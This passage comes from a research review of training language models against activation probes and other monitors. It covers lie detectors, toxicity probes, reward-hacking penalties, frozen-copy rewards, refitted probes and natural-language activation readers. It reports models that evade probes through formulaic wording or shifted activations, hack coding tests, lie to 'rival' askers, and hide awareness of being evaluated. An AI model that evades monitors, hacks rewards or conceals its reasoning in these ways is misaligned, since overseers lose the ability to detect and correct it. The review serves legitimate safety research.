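- A stronger penalty for departing from the model's starting point. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, strengthening this penalty reduced lying towards zero. Weakening it led to about 90% undetected lies, written in increasingly formulaic language.

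A penalty for departing from the starting point makes evasion harder, raising E in the fourth premise, without adding any probes. More probes could help by catching more lies at the same false alarm rate, although the experiment used only one. The preference-training runs with toxicity probes used DPO, the method that finds evasions least readily because it explores little. Their high AUROCs may therefore not carry over to methods that reward outputs the model generates during training.

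### Reward pressure on the model being trained

When a probe reads the activations of the model being trained, the reward can change those activations too. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems whose tests the model could pass without solving the problem. They subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a probe detected this behavior, which they call reward hacking. They ran each experiment with ten seeds.

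Most runs still ended in reward hacking. In all of these runs, the model first exploited errors that the probe already had. Its activations also shifted, but only later, when hacking was common. Wong and colleagues measured this shift by applying the probe to the same responses, using activations from the trained model and from the original model. The probe's score, which runs from 0 to 1, was on average 0.24 lower for the trained model (95% interval 0.12 to 0.37).

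This result needs an explanation because GRPO omits the term that would push the activations directly. Reinforcing outputs with low probe scores may strengthen the internal computations that produce them, and these computations may then lower the scores of other outputs too. Evasion may be slower than under gradient pressure, but using the probe only in the reward does not prevent it.

Wong and colleagues also compared real monitors with artificial ones that returned the correct answer except in a fixed share of cases, chosen at random. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. A model cannot learn to exploit errors that follow no pattern. They estimated that with a 90% accurate artificial monitor, hacking earned an average reward of about 0.8, compared with 1.25 for trying to solve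 the problem.

That result supports one argument for using several probes, which is that they can make different mistakes. But ten probes fitted to samples of the same data, with labels from the same classifier, probably share many errors, and a model can exploit those as it would the errors of a single probe. A probe with more relevant training data was more effective. Wong and colleagues fitted one to examples of hacking from three earlier runs, and it suppressed hacking both in repeats of those runs and in runs with new seeds. In the runs with new seeds, its score still drifted down by 0.32, so the model was learning to evade the probe even while hacking remained suppressed.

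Wehner and Fritz summarise work that trained models specifically to escape monitors. They report that linear probes scoring each token failed, while probes that pool information over tokens kept working. However, Wong and colleagues' models evaded a probe that pools over tokens with an attention mechanism, so pooling is not a reliable defence in general.

### Rewards from a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues avoided pressure on the activations by running their reward probes on a frozen copy of Gemma-3-12B. Their system has two pairs of probes, one for monitoring and one for reward. The monitoring probes locate factual claims in the model's text and estimate whether each is false. When they flag a claim, the model can maintain, retract or correct it, and the reward probes score the retraction or correction. The original model also rates whether the result is readable and on topic, and the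 probe's score is multiplied by these ratings.

After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. That figure includes the monitoring probes and the choice of the best of 32 attempted repairs while the model was answering. It has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinated less without any help | 10 |
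| Inserting repairs into an answer made the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| The repairs resolved the claims they addressed | 13 |

Only the first 10 points reflect a change in what the model writes without monitoring or inserted repairs. The original model already achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and its own repairs inserted into the answer. Much of the headline figure therefore comes from using probes while the model answers, and a developer could not use that part to tell whether training had changed the behaviour.

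The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so the improvement did not come from making fewer claims. In a blind comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, so their general quality seems unchanged. But Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes and graded the hallucinations, so any systematic error in its fact-checking could affect both the reward and the result.

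The probes still worked on the trained model. The monitoring probes, which training had put no direct pressure on, caught 56% of the hallucinations in answers with inserted repairs when they read the trained model's activations, and 85% of the claims they flagged were hallucinations. The reward probes are a harder test because training optimised their scores. When Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among repairs, the share of successful repairs was essentially the same whether the probes read the trained model or the frozen copy, though they checked this with only one seed.

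Running the probe on a frozen copy stops the model from evading it by changing its activations, but the model can still evade it by changing its text. The lie detector in the honesty experiments also read the original model, and the models trained with GRPO evaded it through their wording. Prasad and colleagues attribute their better result to the frozen copy together with the constraints that kept the text natural, and they acknowledge that longer optimisation could still lead to evasion. The rewards also differed. In the honesty experiments, undetected lying earned more than honesty, whereas the hallucination reward gave the model nothing for keeping a false claim. This difference in B, the reward lost by giving up the behaviour, may explain the contrast in results just as well as the design of the probes does.

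## Held-out and refitted probes as the remaining check

A probe kept out of the training objective, or fitted after training, can still show whether a behaviour remains. A developer with eleven probes therefore has to choose how many to train against. So far the evidence favours holding most of them back. Training against ten toxicity probes reduced toxicity no more than training against one, and silencing ten correlated probes lowers an unused probe's score further than silencing one.

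A held-out probe needs no new labels, but it can become inaccurate when the activations change for reasons unrelated to evasion. Refitting a probe adapts it to the changed activations but requires new labelled examples.

### When two probes miss the same responses

A held-out probe is informative only if its errors do not move with those of the probes used in training. Suppose a training probe and a held-out probe each miss a share p of toxic responses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. Both miss a given response with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). Dividing by p gives the held-out probe's miss rate among the responses that the training probe misses:

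p + ρ(1 − p)

Reward pressure moves the model towards those responses. With p = 0.1, the held-out probe misses 10% of them if ρ = 0, 55% if ρ = 0.5, and all of them if ρ = 1. On ordinary data it misses 10% in all three cases, so its accuracy before training does not predict how useful it will be afterwards.

A held-out probe can also lose its independence through repeated use, even if it never enters the training objective, because discarding the models it flags selects for models that evade it. Suppose every training run produces an evasive model, the probe fails to flag 10% of such models, and the developer discards each flagged model and trains another. After twenty runs, the chance that at least one evasive model has passed is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

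Similar directions are one reason for shared errors, although the angle between two probes is a poor measure of the problem. The correlation between the scores of probes u and v is

u·Σv / √((u·Σu)(v·Σv))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If two entries of the activation each have variance 1 and covariance 0.9, the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet their scores have a correlation of 0.9. A developer should therefore count how often two probes miss the same examples, and not rely on a low cosine.

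Shared training data can cause shared errors even between probes with different directions. Wehner and Fritz fitted their held-out toxicity probes on separate samples, but the same text classifier labelled all the samples and measured toxicity at the end. If that classifier labels sarcastic insults as harmless, every probe learns to do the same, and the final measurement will not expose the mistake. Examples from earlier training runs can also fail to cover new runs. Wong and colleagues fitted a probe to three runs of reward hacking, and its score drifted in runs with new seeds but not when they repeated the original three.

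Probes of the same kind also share weaknesses. For example, all linear probes at a layer fail once the class means coincide, whatever data they were fitted to. A different kind of monitor is likely to have different weaknesses. When Wong and colleagues trained a model against a language-model judge that read its responses, the share of reward hacks followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. The judge made slightly more mistakes on responses with either feature. The same presentation could easily mislead another judge that reads text, but there is less reason to expect it to mislead a probe on the activations.

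### Probes fitted after training

Wehner and Fritz fitted two new probes to each model's activations after training it against toxicity. The table compares the new probes' AUROC with that of the held-out probes.

| Training | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient pressure, no probe in the objective | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Gradient pressure, one probe | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Gradient pressure, ten probes | 0.943 | 0.957 |
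| Preference pairs chosen by a text classifier | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference pairs chosen by one probe | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference pairs chosen by ten probes | 0.994 | 0.992 |

After gradient pressure, toxicity was as easy for probes to detect as in the model trained without a penalty. When the objective used a single probe, that probe had an AUROC of 0.942 after training, compared with 0.973 for probes refitted afterward. Wehner and Fritz conclude that toxicity remained linearly separable, but along slightly different directions. If they tested the probes on the 100 held-out prompts, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02 to 0.03, so the results are stronger evidence that toxicity remained linearly separable than that its direction changed.

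The refitted probe's score of 0.770 after preference training with a text classifier is more likely to reflect a poor fit than lost information. The held-out probes still reached 0.866, and with enough data a refitted linear probe should do at least as well, because it could use the same direction. But only 11% of this model's responses were toxic, so 500 responses, the number used to fit the original probes, would have included about 55 toxic examples. With 11 toxic responses in a test set of 100, the standard error would be about 0.09.

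These results come from a one-billion-parameter model and a behaviour that is visible in the output. A larger model may have more ways to encode a property, but training against a frozen probe creates little pressure to use them once the probe's score is low. The behaviour's visibility is the more important limitation, because refitting a probe requires labels. A text classifier can label responses as toxic or harmless after training, but a developer who could label a model's answers as honest or deceptive would already have the check that the probe was meant to provide.

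Wehner and Fritz also say they cannot tell whether preference training removed toxic reasoning or only made the outputs harmless while the reasoning remained. Their AUROC cannot distinguish these cases because a harmless answer counts as a negative example regardless of the computation that produced it.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* repeats the test on larger models. After training the models against harmfulness probes, the researchers fitted a new linear probe at every layer. The table gives the best layer's AUROC on 250 harmful and 250 benign examples.

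| Probes in the objective | Treatment during training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 1 linear | Frozen | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 1 linear | Updated | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 1 linear | Replaced at every step | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 16 non-linear | Frozen | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 non-linear | Updated | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 non-linear | Replaced at every step | 0.84 | 0.86 |

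No figure fell by more than 0.04, and training against non-linear probes did not hide harmfulness from linear ones. The larger monitor left harmfulness slightly harder to read in all six comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.04. This is only weak evidence that adding probes to the objective makes harmfulness harder to read, because each figure has a standard error of about 0.016, the comparisons share test examples, and the two monitors differ in design as well as in the number of probes.

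The direction of the updated and replaced linear probes turned by up to about 90° during training, which is a reason to refit probes instead of relying on an old one alone. The turn doesn't prove that an old held-out probe would fail, because toxicity probes fitted to different samples of the same data had an average cosine of only 0.25, which corresponds to an angle of 76°.

The main weakness of this test is that the harmful and benign examples came from an existing dataset, so the trained model read them but didn't write them. A high AUROC shows that the model still distinguishes harmful text it reads, but not that a new probe would catch the model's own concealed harm. The honesty experiment has a related gap. Refitted probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on data like those used to fit them, but only 0.69 to 0.72 on MASK, the test that measured the improvement in honesty. A probe on the original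 model had reached only 0.73 on MASK.

In one case, a trained model answered a request involving a bomb with a dessert recipe. A fresh probe rated the answer benign on average but gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". Those scores could be a trace of the harmful reading of the request, or they could just reflect the word itself.

### When truth and the expected answer coincide

Refitting can also mislead when all the labels are correct. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1. When asked for the bit, the model should give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite value.

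| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A developer who has never caught the model lying has only ally trials on which to fit a probe. The true bit and the prescribed answer are identical on those trials, so fitting a probe to predict either one gives the same weights. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so if the probe's AUROC for truth is a, its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 1 − a.

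Fitting more probes to ally trials doesn't help, even with different methods, because each method would produce the same probe whichever label the developer had in mind. Some of the probes might disagree on rival trials, which would reveal the ambiguity but not which probes follow the truth.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. The training did not use probes. At the final layer, probes fitted to ally trials scored an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, over three training seeds. Probes fitted to ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still encoded the true bit. A developer who had only the first result could easily conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth. The mixed probes were fitted to about twice as many examples, including labelled rival trials,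 so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

The ambiguity does not always lead to the wrong reading. In two other models, which learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the probes fitted to ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth.

A second experiment shows how refitting can create an apparent change. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions about deceiving rivals without changing its weights. Probes refitted to the ally trials under each of 14 instructions had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while one frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one instruction, the refitted and frozen probes were both perfect on ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986, respectively, on the same rival trials. But freezing is not always safer. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities,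 a probe fitted on the simpler game and then frozen fell to 0.282 in one case where refitted probes reached 1.000.

In the main game the prompt states the bit, so the successful probes may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. The harder version offers some evidence against that explanation. In a model instructed to deceive, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. But all three attempts to train a model by reward to deceive only rivals about an inferred bit failed. The mixed probe's direction also had little control over the reward-trained Gemma model. Adding it to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

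Developers can remedy this by fitting probes on cases that would be labelled differently depending on what the label means. This requires labelled examples of deception, which developers who have never caught the model lying do not have.

### Refitting while training continues

Refitting a probe once, after training, puts no pressure on the model, but refitting it repeatedly during training does, and this worries even some people who favour research on using probes in training. Training against a frozen probe adds little pressure once the probe's score is low, so a new probe may still be able to read the property. Each refit finds whatever is still readable and renews the pressure there. Over many rounds, training could make the property unreadable to any probe without removing it.

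The risk of losing a readable property accumulates over repeated refits, even if the risk at each refit is the same and a model that moved the property to another linear direction under earlier pressure will probably do so again. If every refit had an independent 1% chance of making the property unreadable, the chance that it remained readable after 50 refits would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

The runs in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* that replaced the probes at every step test the argument directly. At the best layer, harmfulness stayed about as readable as it did with frozen probes. Some later layers became harder to read, and only in these runs, which is the kind of damage the argument predicts. The training was also short, at 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, compared with 400 for Wong and colleagues' coding runs.

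The design of the penalty may explain why readability survived. In adversarial removal the texts are fixed, so the model can only defeat a continually retrained linear classifier by making the groups linearly indistinguishable. Here the researchers refitted the probes on a fixed set of labelled texts but penalised the model's own answers. The model could therefore lower the penalty by writing harmless answers while still distinguishing harmful from benign text in the fixed set. Refitting is probably more dangerous when the model doesn't have this option, for example when it would lose a lot by giving up the behaviour.

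Some people expect reward pressure to damage probes less than training with gradients through the probe, because reward training takes no derivative through the monitor. Others expect it to damage more probes, because they think a gradient through one probe mostly teaches the model to defeat that probe. Wong and colleagues showed that reward pressure can shift a model's activations, but they measured the shift with the probe used in the reward, so their result doesn't show how much other probes are damaged.

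### Keeping internals out of training

Refitting is part of a wider dispute over whether developers should train on activations at all. Wehner and Fritz note that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" in 2025.

The argument against training on a model's activations is that developers should keep some way of testing the model out of training. A developer who trains only on outputs can still check the model's written reasoning, and then its activations. If the developer trains on the activations and signs of bad behaviour disappear, the model may have improved or its activations may have become misleading, and the developer has no earlier stage of the computation left to check.

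Supporters of the research reply that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and that there is no reason in principle to accept this for outputs but not for activations. They add that activations may reveal things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. They also expect training to take the easiest route, so evading a monitor only has to be harder than changing the behaviour, not impossible. This is the condition E(k) > B from the original argument for reading more directions, and the toxicity experiments give little sign that adding frozen probes achieves it.

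Another reply is that interpretability includes many tools, so non-linear probes may still work if linear ones break, and a model trained against a probe for one property may remain readable for others. It is also unsettled whether today's tools are reliable enough to serve as a final test. Critics answer that this misplaces the burden of proof, since AI companies tend to adopt a useful method unless someone has already shown that it does harm.

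Evidence could change minds on both sides. Critics want a held-out detector they can be confident the training has not compromised. Supporters say misleading activations alone would not change their minds. They would want to see either that the method had broken the evaluation without improving behaviour, or that the tool it broke was useful and important. They also list questions that experiments could answer, such as whether a property stays readable by later probes after training against a frozen one, and how much harder evasion becomes without a derivative.

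On the question about frozen probes, the harmfulness and honesty experiments count against the claim that training on activations always makes a property unreadable. The researchers present the results as evidence against a categorical ban on such training, but agree with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind that both its benefits and its risks need more research. However, the experiments used texts whose labels were already known, so they do not provide what critics ask for, a detector that would catch a hidden behaviour nobody had labelled.

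### Readers that translate activations into text

A monitor that describes activations in words may detect things that a probe misses. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction.

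The method uses no labels for deception or toxicity, so it does not inherit the confusion between truth and the prescribed answer from labelled examples. It can also reveal things that nobody thought to fit a probe for. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported their audit findings with independent methods. Lindsey writes that one of the main aims of Anthropic's interpretability team is now to monitor for misalignment that a model does not put into words.

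Training does not explicitly reward these readers for faithful descriptions, and a description could omit a small component of the activation that strongly affects behaviour. They also read the same activations as a probe, so they cannot report information that is missing from the layer they read. It is not yet known whether their descriptions stay accurate after a developer has trained the model against a probe.
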